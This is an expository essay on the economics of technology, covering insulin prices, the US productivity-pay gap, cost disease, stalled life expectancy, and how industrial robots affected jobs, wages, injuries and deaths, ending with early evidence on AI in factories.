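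The cuts probably cost the manufacturers less than they appear to. In 2019 the manufacturers kept only about 19 cents of each list-price dollar, so a cut of 70% to 78% brought the list price close to what they already received. The cuts mainly helped patients whose payments depended on the list price.

In 2025 dollars, the average payment for a month's supply fell from $39.13 in 2018 to $18.26 in 2025 for people with commercial insurance, and from $212.81 to $70.93 for those paying cash or using assistance schemes. Murphy and colleagues partly credit TrumpRx, a government website that directs patients to discounts, including several at $35 a month. But the site opened in February 2026, after the period their figures cover.

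Some people still pay much more than the average for insulin. *Nearly 40% of insulin users pay more than $150 a month* (Myshko, 2026) describes an American Diabetes Association survey in which 72% paid more than $35 a month. This is hard to reconcile with an average of $18.26, although many patients use two kinds of insulin and those who struggle to pay may be more likely to respond. KFF's *Exploring Insulin Cost-Sharing Caps for Patients with Private Coverage* (2026) reports that 29 states and Washington, D.C. had capped patients' insulin payments under private insurance by November 2026. These caps do not apply to most plans that employers fund themselves, which covered 63% of workers with employer insurance in 2024. A national cap for private plans was still a proposal.

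To lower the price, California signed a $50 million contract with Civica, a non-profit drug maker, and in January 2026 began selling glargine under its own label, CalRx. The Indian company Biocon makes the insulin, and Civica is still developing its own. The table compares prices for 1,500 units in pens, a month's supply at 50 units a day.

| Insulin glargine, five pens | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
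| Estimated competitive price | $6.50–$32.83 | Barber and colleagues |
| Price paid by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières | $10.70 | Barber and colleagues |
| CalRx, price to pharmacies | $45 | CalRx (2025) |
| CalRx, recommended maximum retail price | $55 | CalRx |
| Lantus, price to pharmacies | over $92 | CalMatters (2025) |

Hart (2026) reports in *Newsom Promotes Affordable Insulin* that California distributed just over 120,000 packs in seven months. That would supply about 17,000 people, while 3.7 million adults in the state have diagnosed diabetes, though many do not use insulin. Some pharmacists had not heard of the product. Health economist Geoffrey Joyce called the effort largely symbolic for now, which seems fair given the volume. Civica plans to add a rapid-acting insulin.

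### Competition, patents and public purchasing

Competition explains much of the difference in price between the two drugs. The wartime penicillin programme taught more than twenty companies to make the same product, and buyers could easily switch between them. Insulin had few makers, and each sold its own versions in its own pens. Patients could not stop buying insulin when the price rose, so the companies had little reason to pass on lower costs.

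Patents affected prices most when their owners used them to exclude rivals. Streptomycin, another early antibiotic, was fully covered by patents, yet its value per pound fell from about $2,900 in 1946 to $81 in 1954. Costello attributes this kind of price competition to different firms producing and marketing the drugs. Prices of broad-spectrum antibiotics held up better once the same companies made and marketed them and refused to sell in bulk.

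The Army bought most of the early penicillin at a high price, which gave companies a reason to build plants quickly. Many countries have used public purchasing to make insulin cheaper, and in Chinese public tenders some analogues now cost less than human insulin. American purchasing was split among many insurers, and Medicare could not negotiate drug prices until Congress changed the law in 2022.

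Further cuts in production costs can lower insulin prices only slightly. Human insulin costs about $3 a vial to make, so even if AI or some other technique made production free, the saving would be only about $3.

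## The United States since 1973: computers, pay and life expectancy

American output per hour grew 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 but only 1.2% a year between 1979 and 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. The slowdown was surprising because businesses were buying computers in large numbers. In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the New York Times Book Review that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics."

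Productivity growth sped up in the late 1990s, but by then the pay of typical workers had fallen well behind productivity. Life expectancy stopped rising after 2010, although average income kept growing.

### Computers in the productivity statistics

Triplett (1998), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, reviewed economists' explanations for the paradox. One is that computers were still a small part of the economy. Equipment adds to output growth roughly in proportion to the share of income it earns. If computers earned 1% of national income, a 20% increase in their number would add only about 0.2% to output.

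Poor measurement is another possible explanation for the slowdown. Many computers went to banks, insurers and offices, whose output is hard to count. A cash machine lets a customer withdraw money at midnight, but statisticians may record no extra output. Services were hard to measure before 1973 too, so poor measurement explains the slowdown only to the extent that services became a larger part of the economy or harder to measure.

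Paul David's comparison with the electric motor suggested that the gains from computers would come late, and some did. The table uses figures from *Growing inequalities, reflecting growing employer power, have generated a productivity–pay gap*, published in 2021 by the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a Washington think tank with close links to trade unions. Pay includes benefits and is adjusted for consumer prices.

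| Period | Output per hour (% a year) | Average pay (% a year) | Median pay (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1979 | 1.06 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| 1979–1995 | 1.38 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| 1995–2000 | 2.33 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 2000–2007 | 2.19 | 1.19 | 0.65 |
| 2007–2019 | 1.11 | 0.62 | 0.33 |

Economists usually credit the faster growth in output per hour that began around 1995 to rapid improvements in computer chips and heavy investment in computers by other industries. The faster growth lasted about ten years. Output per hour then grew more slowly than it had before 1995, even as smartphones and broadband spread, and economists still disagree about why.

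### How far pay fell behind

Productivity and pay grew more or less together from 1948 until the 1970s. EPI's *The Productivity–Pay Gap* (2026), the best-known comparison of the two, reports that output per hour rose by 93% between the end of 1979 and early 2026, while the pay of production and non-supervisory workers, about 80% of the private-sector workforce, rose by 34%. *Workers' Compensation*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, calls claims of a divergence false.

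Much of the disagreement comes from whose pay researchers count and which price index they use to adjust it for inflation. Jacob Greenspon, Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers tried several combinations of these choices in the International Productivity Monitor (2021). Output per hour, after subtracting depreciation, grew by 1.3% a year from 1976 to 2019. The table shows how fast pay, including benefits, grew over the same years.

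| Whose pay | Output prices (% a year) | PCE index (% a year) | Consumer price index (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all workers | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Median worker | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Production and non-supervisory workers | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Average pay adjusted with the PCE (personal consumption expenditures) index grew as fast as productivity. But an average rises when a few people at the top earn much more. Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens of EPI report in the same journal that the annual wages of the top 1% rose by 160% between 1979 and 2019, while the median hourly wage rose by 15%. The median is the better guide to ordinary living standards, and its growth was at most slightly more than half that of productivity, whichever price index is used.

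Measured pay growth still depends on which price index is used to adjust for inflation. The consumer price index (CPI) covers what households buy for themselves. The personal consumption expenditures (PCE) index also counts some of the health care that employers and governments buy for them, and it adjusts faster when people switch to cheaper goods. Over 43 years, growth of 0.7% a year raises median pay by about 35%, while growth of 0.4% raises it by about 19%. Productivity rose by about 74% over the same period.

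Counting only wages exaggerates the gap between productivity and pay, because employers now provide more of people's pay as health insurance and pensions. Total pay was 1.05 times wages in 1961 and 1.16 times in 2019. But benefits have added little to the median worker's pay growth since 1979. In EPI's figures, the median wage grew by 0.35% a year from 1979 to 2019, and median pay with benefits grew by 0.38%. The second figure may be too high, because researchers don't observe the median worker's benefits. They apply the national average ratio of total pay to wages, which is probably higher for better-paid workers.

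EPI also subtracts depreciation from output, which narrows the gap. Firms have to spend part of what they produce on replacing worn-out or obsolete equipment, so that part can't go to pay. Subtracting depreciation lowers measured productivity growth between 1979 and 2019 from 1.56% to 1.36% a year.

Median pay grew about one percentage point a year more slowly than productivity. In its 2021 analysis, EPI attributes 62% of this gap to growing inequality among workers, 19% to a falling labour share and 19% to consumer prices rising faster than output prices. Since 2000 the labour share has accounted for almost half of the gap. The price component depends on EPI's use of the CPI to adjust pay for inflation. It would disappear with the PCE index, because in Greenspon, Stansbury and Summers's table, pay adjusted with that index grew slightly faster than pay adjusted with output prices.

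EPI blames government policy for the other two causes and calculates that without them the median worker would have earned $9 more an hour in 2019. Mishel and Bivens attribute 55% of the gap to unnecessarily high unemployment, weaker unions and the way governments managed globalisation. They attribute another 20% to changes such as contracts that stop people from moving to a competitor. They estimated these effects separately and added them up, so they may have counted some of the effect twice, because import competition can also weaken unions.

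### Does faster productivity growth still raise pay?

Pay can fall behind productivity even if productivity is still pushing it up, because other factors can hold pay down. Greenspon, Stansbury and Summers compare pay to the water in a bucket that someone is filling with a hose. If the level hardly rises, the hose may be leaking, and opening the tap further may not help. But if the bucket has a hole, more water still raises the level or at least slows its fall.

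Stansbury and Summers (2017), in *Productivity and Pay*, tested whether pay grew faster when productivity did. They used three-year averages because employers take time to adjust pay, and they allowed for unemployment, which makes it harder for workers to get a raise. Between 1975 and 2015, when productivity growth was one percentage point higher, pay growth was 0.73 points higher for the median worker and 0.53 points higher for production and non-supervisory workers. The late 1990s fit this pattern, with median pay growing about 1% a year after hardly growing for 16 years.

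They concluded that something unrelated to productivity growth has held pay down. They also tested whether technology could be the cause. If new machines raised output mainly by replacing workers, the gap between productivity and pay should have widened fastest when productivity grew fastest. They found little evidence of this, except in the labour share since 2000.

EPI replied on the day the paper came out that small changes to the unemployment variable substantially weakened some of the results. The 2021 update by Greenspon, Stansbury and Summers gives a slightly lower range for the median worker, 0.5 to 0.7 points. They found no link between productivity and median pay in Canada, though the data there are poor. They suggest that wages in a small, open economy depend more on what happens abroad.

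The American result is a correlation based on 41 overlapping three-year averages, and it can't establish causation. A boom may raise both productivity and pay, and rising wages may push firms to invest in better machines. But the result is hard to reconcile with the view that productivity growth no longer helps typical workers at all. It is more compatible with EPI's account of the causes. In later work, Stansbury and Summers also blame workers' weaker bargaining power for slow wage growth.

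### Jobs and the labour share in 19 countries

Autor and Salomons (2018), in *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, studied 28 industries in 19 rich countries from 1970 to 2007, using growth in total factor productivity (TFP) to measure technological progress. Statisticians calculate an industry's TFP partly from its labour share, so comparing the two directly would show a link even if none existed. To avoid this, Autor and Salomons used TFP growth in the same industry in other countries.

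When an industry's TFP rose by an extra 2.6%, its employment and total wage bill both fell by about 1.1% over the next five years, compared with other industries. Its real output rose by 1.2%, but the money value of that output fell by 0.6%, so prices fell by about 1.8% and buyers got much of the gain. Because the wage bill fell by more than the value of output, the industry's labour share also fell, by about 0.6%.

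Other industries more than made up for the lost jobs. Cheaper inputs helped firms that bought from the improving industry to expand, and higher incomes raised demand throughout the economy. But nothing offset the fall in the labour share. The effect on the labour share was absent in the 1970s and strong from the 1980s, which fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that displacement in the United States grew stronger after 1987. This effect does not explain why the labour share fell even faster in the 2000s.

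These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Stansbury and Summers, who found little connection between productivity growth and the American labour share before 2000. Data on many industries in 19 countries can reveal an effect too small to see in one country's national figures. Pay can also rise with productivity but more slowly, so that the labour share falls. TFP covers all kinds of improvement, so the study can't show how much of the effect came from automation. Patent counts gave similar results, which makes technology a more likely cause.

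### What innovators kept

A smaller share of income for workers does not necessarily mean large profits for inventors and the firms that use their ideas. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the gains from new technology between 1948 and 2001. The estimate counts only profits above the normal return on an investment, which Nordhaus named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter.

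Suppose a firm cuts the cost of a product from $10 to $9. If it can keep 7% of the saving, it charges $9.07 and makes an extra 7 cents on each unit. Rivals then copy the idea or find a better one, and this extra profit shrinks by 20% a year. After ten years less than 1 cent is left, and buyers save almost the whole dollar.

Nordhaus took the 20% from evidence on how long firms keep renewing their patents. He estimated the 7% from the profits of all American businesses outside farming. In his model, an economy with steady productivity growth has an extra profit margin of

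μ = αh / (λ − h)

where h is TFP growth, α is the share of the gain that innovators keep in the first year, and λ is the rate at which that share shrinks. If innovators keep a large share, profit margins should be much higher when TFP grows faster. Eight versions of the estimate gave values of α between 5.9% and 10.4%.

Nordhaus then added up the future gains from an innovation, assuming that the economy grows by 3% a year and discounting later profits by 10% a year. The total gain keeps growing while the innovator's part shrinks, so the innovator's share of the total is much smaller than the first-year share. In a simple version of this calculation, a first-year share of 7% becomes 1.8% of the total, and a first-year share of 8.3%, the average of the eight estimates, becomes 2.2%. Nordhaus's own range is 1.3% to 3.3%.

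Both profits and measured productivity tend to rise in booms, which makes the first-year share hard to estimate. It is also an average for the whole economy, and Nordhaus notes that drug companies seem to keep a much larger share. His data end in 2001, before most of the fall in the American labour share. He used the result to argue that investors in the late 1990s had expected far too much from internet and computer firms. If those firms could keep 90% of the gains from faster productivity growth, their value would have risen by $5.8 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000, compared with only $410 billion if they could keep 7%.

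Nordhaus concludes that consumers received most of the benefits of innovation, but he measured only the innovators' share, which was 2%. The other 98% could have gone to buyers as lower prices or to workers as higher wages, and his data can't distinguish the two because neither adds to profits. The estimate also doesn't show which households or workers benefited, so it is compatible with the slow growth of median pay.

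### Why services grew dearer as goods grew cheaper

The economist William Baumol argued in 1967 that productivity gains in manufacturing can make services such as health care more expensive. Suppose a factory worker and a nurse each earn $20 an hour. The factory worker makes 10 lamps an hour, so the labour in a lamp costs $2. The nurse sees two patients an hour, so the labour in a visit costs $10. Better machines then let the factory worker make 20 lamps an hour, and the factory raises pay to $40. If the nurse's employer matches that pay to keep her, the labour in a visit rises to $20, while the labour in a lamp still costs $2.

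The hospital has to raise pay too, or its nurses will leave for better-paid work. The labour in a lamp still costs $2, but a visit now costs $20, although the nurse's work hasn't changed. Economists call this *cost disease*. The name makes it sound worse than it is, because an hour's pay still buys two visits and now buys 20 lamps instead of 10.

In Autor and Salomons's data, TFP grew by about 4.5% a year from 1970 to 2007 in electrical and optical equipment, which includes computers, and fell by 0.2% a year in health and social work. If wages and other costs had risen equally in both industries and prices had followed costs, health care would have become almost six times as expensive relative to electrical equipment. Demand for health care held up because people don't substitute electrical goods for medical treatment. Hours worked in health grew by 2.9% a year, while hours in electrical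 equipment fell slightly.

The fall in health TFP probably reflects poor measurement, since many treatments improved during those years. Baumol's argument also does not explain every rise in medical prices. Insulin, for example, became more expensive in the United States because of how companies priced it, even though it stayed cheap to make.

Cost disease is harmless only if everyone's pay keeps up with rising costs. Between 1979 and 2019, hourly wages in the United States rose by 63% at the 95th percentile and by 15% at the median. Hospitals need many highly paid professionals, so their costs could rise much faster than an ordinary patient's pay. Employers' insurance payments count as pay, but part of the increase in these payments only covered higher prices for the same care.

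### Life expectancy after 2010

In July 2026, Khanna and colleagues found that the American Preston curve had stopped moving up. They compared states in 1980, 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019, and counties in 2000, 2010 and 2019, fitting a separate curve for each year and weighting places by population. Until 2010, both income and life expectancy rose in the states, and the curve moved up each decade. From 2010 to 2019, incomes kept rising, but life expectancy stagnated or fell. The curve also became steeper because poorer places did worse.

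Incomes in 2010 were unusually low after the financial crisis, which could have distorted the comparison. Using 2006 incomes instead gave the same pattern, as did adjusting for local living costs or replacing income with the share of people with a college degree. The stall appeared among both men and women, and among both Black and white Americans. Death rates worsened mainly among people under 64 and kept improving among people over 75.

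Khanna and colleagues also predicted each county's life expectancy in 2019, assuming that social and economic factors were still related to life expectancy as they had been in 2010. Changes in income, wealth, education and health insurance predicted longer lives than people actually had, while changes in poverty, inequality, marriage and social ties predicted shorter ones. They think social conditions may have cancelled out some of the benefit of higher incomes. But each prediction used only one factor, and the factors are closely related, so the results can't show how much any of them mattered.

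The study describes a pattern but does not identify its cause. It compares places, not individuals, and its data end before the Covid-19 pandemic. The researchers suggest several explanations, including that average income may no longer reflect what people can spend on their health, because care and housing cost more or because a few people receive much of the growth. The gap between productivity and pay fits this idea, but its timing does not, because the gap opened in the 1970s and life expectancy kept rising for another thirty years.

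Another possibility is that Americans have become more isolated and less trusting since the financial crisis. Job loss may also play a part, and two of the researchers had earlier linked industrial robots to deaths in midlife. Some demographers instead blame harm that certain generations suffered early in life, such as lead exposure. That could explain deaths in middle age, but younger adults, who grew up after lead exposure had fallen sharply, also did badly.

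Life expectancy may also have been rising unusually fast before 2010. Treatment for heart disease improved quickly in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and life expectancy may have returned to a slower trend once most patients were receiving it. However, older people probably gained most from those treatments, and their death rates kept falling after 2010.

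## Industrial robots since 1993: prices, pay, injuries and deaths

Industrial robots are one suspected cause of the rise in deaths among middle-aged Americans. Economists know more about robots than about most machines because the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade body, has surveyed suppliers since 1993 to count them by country and industry.

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counts a machine as an industrial robot if it works without an operator and its owner can reprogram it for different tasks, such as welding, painting, assembly or packing. Looms, lifts and cranes don't qualify. Between 1993 and 2007 the number of robots grew fourfold in the United States and western Europe. The United States added 1.0 robot per 1,000 workers and western Europe added 1.6. Car makers used 38% of the robots and electronics firms 15%, so some industries and towns changed far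 more than others.

### Productivity and prices

In *Robots at work*, Graetz and Michaels (2018) compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. Because successful industries may buy more robots, they used an instrumental variable, the share of an industry's working hours in 1980 spent on jobs that robots could later do, such as welding. They estimate that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour. Robots also raised total factor productivity and lowered output prices. Total employment did not fall significantly, but low-skilled workers' share of it did.

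That is about as much as steam added to British productivity growth between 1850 and 1910, by Crafts's estimates. But *Robots at work?* (Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner, 2024) found that the result depends heavily on which industries the comparison includes. The original sample contained farming, construction, utilities and education, which had almost no robots. Schools and car factories differ in many ways that have nothing to do with robots, and researchers using the instrument cannot remove fixed differences between industries.

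The table gives estimates from the 2021 version of the re-analysis, which also adjusts for trade and the age of the workforce. Each number is the difference in log growth from 1993 to 2007 between the industry where robot use rose least and the one where it rose most.

| Outcome | All 14 industries | Manufacturing and mining only |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | +1.21 | +0.61 |
| TFP | +0.91 | +0.72 |
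| Output price | −0.88 | −0.50 (not significant) |
| Hours worked | −0.68 | +0.62 (not significant) |
| Average wage | +0.05 (not significant) | −0.05 |

In the industries that used robots, the effect on output per hour was half as large. Bekhtiar and colleagues estimate that robots contributed about 0.25 percentage points a year across the whole economy, instead of 0.36. Wages fell slightly where robots spread most.

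If input prices did not change, dividing the fall in output prices by the rise in TFP gives a rough measure of pass-through, the share of the productivity gain that reaches buyers. It is 97% for all the industries and 69% for those that used robots. However, the margin of error on the smaller price effect is wide enough to include both no price cut and complete pass-through. Bekhtiar and colleagues also cite evidence that firms with robots charge higher margins over cost. The evidence that robots raised productivity is therefore stronger than the evidence that they made goods cheaper.

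### Jobs and pay in American local labour markets

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared 722 American commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people live and work. Nobody had counted the robots in each zone, so they estimated the number from the zone's industries. As a simplified example, if 10% of a zone's workers made cars and American car makers added 50 robots per 1,000 workers, the car industry added 5 robots per 1,000 workers to the zone's estimate.

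The instrumental variable was robot adoption in five European countries. European factories adopted robots earlier, so their purchases reflect what robots could do in each industry rather than local problems in a particular American town.

Between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of people with a job in a US commuting zone by 0.39 percentage points, and hourly wages by 0.77%, relative to other zones. The employment loss is about six jobs per robot. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that a robot does the work of about three people, so many of the other jobs were probably lost in construction, shops and personal services because they had fewer customers.

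Machinists, assemblers, welders and other manual workers lost the most jobs. Wages fell mainly in the lower third of the pay distribution, but among people without a college degree they fell at all but the highest pay levels. Even workers with a master's degree or doctorate did not gain.

Jobs and wages in the most exposed zones followed no unusual trend between 1970 and 1990, so an older local decline is an unlikely explanation. The results also held without Detroit, the most exposed zone. The estimates would still be biased if something other than robots hurt the same industries in Europe and America at the same time.

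When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the period to 2014, the employment loss was 40% smaller and the wage loss 40% larger. They suggest that wages kept adjusting and that this reversed part of the fall in employment.

### Why industry, regional and firm comparisons disagree

A regional comparison measures how one place did relative to another. Suppose robots eliminate 10 jobs in Detroit, while cheaper cars leave people in Denver with more to spend, and that spending creates 3 jobs there. The gap between the cities is 13 jobs, but the country has lost only 7.

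Acemoglu and Restrepo corrected for this with a model of trade between zones that counts cheaper goods and the extra income of capital owners. They estimate that, nationally, one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered wages by 0.42% and the employment rate by 0.2 percentage points, or about 3.3 jobs per robot. At that rate, the 120,000 robots added between 1993 and 2007 would have eliminated about 400,000 jobs, compared with 756,000 on the local estimate. The national figure depends on several assumptions, including that robots cut the cost of the tasks they take over by about 30%.

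The model also suggests that robot makers and the specialist firms that install, program and maintain robots keep part of the saving, because there are not enough of these firms to meet new demand easily. About two-thirds of the cost of a robot goes to these specialists.

Comparisons between industries leave out jobs that robots create or destroy in other industries, such as those in Detroit's shops. Their results also depend on which industries are included. In Bekhtiar and colleagues' data, hours worked fell by about 16% in manufacturing and mining and rose by about 2% in industries with few robots. Within manufacturing and mining, hours fell less where robots spread more, but adding the industries with few robots to the comparison makes robots look harmful to employment.

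Comparing firms can suggest that robots create jobs even when the industry as a whole is losing them. Suppose one of two rival makers of car seats buys a robot, cuts its price and takes orders from the other. It hires 10 people and its rival dismisses 15, so the industry loses 5 jobs.

*Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) studied 55,390 firms in France between 2010 and 2015. The 598 firms that adopted robots employed 20% of manufacturing workers. Hours worked at these firms rose by 10.9%, and wages there rose modestly, according to MIT News. But where robot use in an industry rose by 20 percentage points, total employment in that industry fell by 3.2%. Labour's share of income fell at the adopters, and it fell by more across the industry because the adopters were large and grew faster than their competitors.

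These are associations, and growing firms may be more likely to buy robots. Firm data still contain information that the IFR's counts lack. Deng, Mueller and colleagues (2023) point out that researchers need data on individual workplaces to test whether robots replace certain groups of workers or make them more useful.

Germany had many more robots per worker than the United States, but the robots did not reduce total employment. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) compared German counties from 1994 to 2014 using social security records. An earlier version, *Adjusting to Robots* (2018), estimated that each robot eliminated two manufacturing jobs and that new service jobs fully offset the loss. Labour's share of income fell in Germany too, while output per worker rose.

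Few German factory workers lost their jobs to robots. Plants moved existing staff to new tasks, often better paid, and hired fewer young people, who went into services instead. More young people also chose university over vocational training. Workers who stayed at their plant earned more, but those who had to leave took large pay cuts that they did not easily make up. Manufacturing job losses were about half as large as in the United States and occurred mostly in places with weak unions.

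Chinese workers seem to have fared more like Americans. Brookings' *Keeping workers safe in the automation revolution* cites research by Osea Giuntella, Yi Lu and Tianyi Wang that found similar losses of jobs and pay in China, mostly among less-educated workers. The estimated effect of robots on employment therefore depends on the country as well as the method.

### Why American productivity did not boom

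When Acemoglu and Restrepo first released their results, the Center for Economic and Policy Research in Washington (CEPR, 2017) objected that output per worker should have risen quickly if robots were destroying many jobs. American productivity had grown by less than 1% a year over the previous decade, compared with 3% from 1995 to 2005. In manufacturing it had grown by less than 0.2% a year for four years, even though factories were installing about 22,000 robots a year, more than ever before.

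The objection is strong against the claim that robots were taking all the jobs, but weaker against Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates, because the effects they estimate are too small to produce a boom. If each of the 120,000 robots added by 2007 did the work of three people, together they did the work of 360,000 people, or 0.3% of the workforce, which would raise output per worker by about 0.3% over 14 years.

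In manufacturing alone, 22,000 new robots a year could have replaced about 66,000 of roughly 12 million workers, or 0.5% a year. Some of the new robots only replaced old ones, but something else must still have held productivity back.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on Graetz and Michaels's estimate, which implies a gain of about 5% over 14 years. Western Europe's 1.6 extra robots per 1,000 workers would directly replace only about 0.5% of its labour. This calculation ignores any gains from faster production lines or better quality. But firms that bought robots probably also rebuilt their plants and bought other machines, as firms did when they installed electric motors, so a comparison of industries could attribute the gains from all these changes to robots.

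### Injuries at work

Robots take over some dangerous tasks, but they can also hit people they do not detect. Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, studied which effect was larger, using injury reports that about 80,000 American workplaces a year sent to the federal safety regulator between 2005 and 2011. They estimated local robot exposure as Acemoglu and Restrepo did.

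They report that an increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers, or one standard deviation, cut injuries by about 1.2 a year per 100 full-time workers, or 16% of the average. In manufacturing, the cut was 1.75, or 28%. The injury rate is measured per hour worked, so it did not fall just because fewer people had jobs.

Injuries that led to restricted work or a move to other duties became less common, but those that kept people off work did not. Places that later got more robots had not already been getting safer between 1996 and 2001, which supports the view that robots caused the decline. The researchers value the avoided injuries at about $1.7 billion a year. This is probably too high, because they applied the effect to all US workers in 2011, although it appeared only in manufacturing.

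The German part of the study followed 6,228 people between 1994 and 2016 and measured each person's exposure to robots by the industry they had worked in in 1994. When exposure rose by one standard deviation, the chance of having a disability fell by 5% and the chance of doing very physical work fell by 4%. A second method, based on the trade people had trained for, gave a 29% fall in disability. For the workforce as a whole, the fall is probably closer to 5%, since people who trained for factory trades were more likely to be exposed to robots.

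Robots may reduce nonfatal injuries but increase deaths. *Automation and Diverging Health Risks* (Ang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares 33 American states and finds that a 10% rise in robot exposure cut nonfatal injuries by 0.9% but raised fatal ones by 1.3%. This implies about 33,000 fewer injuries and 42 more deaths a year between 1996 and 2010. The paper values the avoided injuries at $1.9 billion a year and the additional deaths at $262 million to $516 million.

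Robots can't have directly killed that many people. Ang and colleagues cite a manual search of official records that found 41 robot-related deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2017, fewer than their estimate implies for a single year. Most of the extra deaths would have to come from indirect effects, such as people moving to more dangerous work, or from other differences between the states. In South Korea, which has more robots per worker than any other country, robots caused 6 of the 203 deaths in factory maintenance accidents between 2014 and 2018.

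Robots appear to have made work safer in China. The number of industrial robots there rose from about 127,000 in 2013 to 757,000 in 2019. VoxDev's *How robots have improved worker safety in China* (2025) summarises research by Luo, Tang, Yang and Zou, who found that serious accidents and deaths at work fell faster in cities with more exposure to robots. The result held when they excluded mining cities.

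The researchers attribute roughly 70% of the improvement in both measures to robots, which seems very high. The figures come from city governments' bulletins, and if inspectors tightened safety rules first in the cities that were automating, the estimate would include the effect of those rules too. A separate household survey supports the direction of the effect. In it, a rise of one standard deviation in robot exposure lowered a worker's chance of injury by 2.25 percentage points, and older and less-educated workers benefited most. Job losses explained less than 2% of the fall in accidents and deaths, most of which came from people doing the same jobs more safely.

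### Mental health and deaths in midlife

Robots may have harmed people who never worked near one. In the American areas where injuries fell, Gihleb and colleagues found that a rise of one standard deviation in robot exposure increased deaths from drugs and alcohol by 10.5%. It also increased the average number of days a month that people reported poor mental health, which was 3.7, by 14.9%. Suicides did not change significantly. The actual rise in robots between 2005 and 2011 was much smaller than one standard deviation, and implies about 3% more of these deaths and 4% more days of poor mental health.

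There are two reasons to be cautious about the estimate for deaths. The study gives an average of 391 drug and alcohol deaths per 100,000 people, roughly ten times the expected rate, so the category may include other causes. The study period also includes the financial crisis, which hit car-making areas hard.

O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani (2022), in *Death by Robots?*, found that automation raised overall death rates among men and women aged 45 to 54 in an earlier period, 1993 to 2007. Deaths from overdoses, suicide, homicide and heart disease increased, though the pattern varied by age and sex. Penn LDI, a health research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, puts the effect of each extra robot per 1,000 workers at 8 more deaths per 100,000 men and 4 more per 100,000 women in that age group. Syfy reported that automation could account for 12% of the rise in overdose deaths among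 working-age adults in those years.

The United States had roughly 20 million men and 20 million women aged 45 to 54, and added about one robot per 1,000 workers over the period, so the estimates imply about 2,400 extra deaths a year by 2007. At the value Ang and colleagues put on a life, these deaths would cost $15 billion to $30 billion a year, far more than the $1.9 billion gain from fewer injuries. But like the local estimate of job losses, this total is based on comparing exposed places with others, so it leaves out any benefit that the whole country shared.

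Ang and colleagues found that hospital stays for injuries, mental disorders and alcohol or drug abuse fell overall in areas with more robots. Young people benefited most, while people over 45, white people and men tended to do worse. The age difference fits O'Brien and colleagues' findings on deaths in middle age.

In Germany, Gihleb and colleagues found no significant effect of robots on life satisfaction or on the chance of doing mentally stressful work. Job satisfaction rose slightly in the group they tracked through vocational training. They think these results are mainly due to new service jobs replacing the lost factory jobs. They had no data on causes of death in Germany. But another study of similar German data found that mental health declined as robots spread.

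Policy may explain part of the difference between the two countries. O'Brien and colleagues found that robots caused a smaller rise in deaths from suicide and overdose among middle-aged men in states with more generous Medicaid and unemployment benefits. The rise was larger where the minimum wage was low or where "right-to-work" laws weakened unions. States with generous benefits differ from others in many ways, so this does not prove that the benefits saved lives. The result for unions is consistent with the German finding that job losses were worse where unions were weak.

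### Chinese imports and opioids as other explanations

Imports from China grew quickly in the same years and closed many American factories. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that these imports reduced local employment by about 2.5 times as much as robots did. The economists Justin Pierce and Peter Schott found that fatal overdoses rose more in areas more exposed to trade with China, so a study that doesn't account for imports could attribute their effects to robots.

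Robots and imports mostly affected different industries, which makes their effects easier to separate. Gihleb and colleagues' results for injuries, drug deaths and mental health changed little when they allowed for exposure to Chinese trade and for separate trends in manufacturing areas. But the import shock was so much larger that even a small error in measuring it could distort the estimate for robots.

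The effect of opioid painkillers is harder to separate from that of robots. Doctors prescribed many more opioids from the late 1990s, and may have prescribed most in industrial towns, where more people had been injured at work. Overdoses could then have risen in the towns that got robots even if the robots had done no harm. O'Brien and colleagues examined whether the effect of robots varied with the supply of prescription opioids and, according to the IET, a British engineering institution, concluded that limiting the supply could reduce the harm from automation. Prescriptions would not easily explain the extra homicides.

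Plant closures are a more direct test of whether job loss raises deaths, because the date of the shock is clear. *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality* (2020), by Venkataramani, Bair, O'Brien and Alexander Tsai, covers closures between 1999 and 2016. Overdose deaths rose substantially in the affected counties after the closures, especially among white men of working age. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions* to the overdose epidemic concludes that several such studies give relatively good evidence that losing work opportunities raises overdose deaths. Car plants can close for many reasons besides robots, so these studies support a link from lost jobs to deaths but don't show that robots caused the job losses.

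## AI in factories: early losses and later growth

Industrial AI, meaning AI used in making physical goods, learns from a factory's own data, whereas most industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer has programmed. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies the effects of industrial AI using Census records on tens of thousands of American manufacturers. At first, plants with more AI were less productive than similar plants with less of it. Later, the early adopters that stayed in business grew slightly faster than other firms.

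### What the software does on a production line

Predictive maintenance is one of the most established uses of AI in factories. Sensors on a motor or gearbox send readings to software trained to recognize normal operation. When the readings drift, the software alerts staff, who can replace the part before it stops the line. OECD's *AI in manufacturing*, a review of European industry, points out that some kinds of failure are rare, so the software has few examples to learn from. A model that works on one type of machine may also fail on another.

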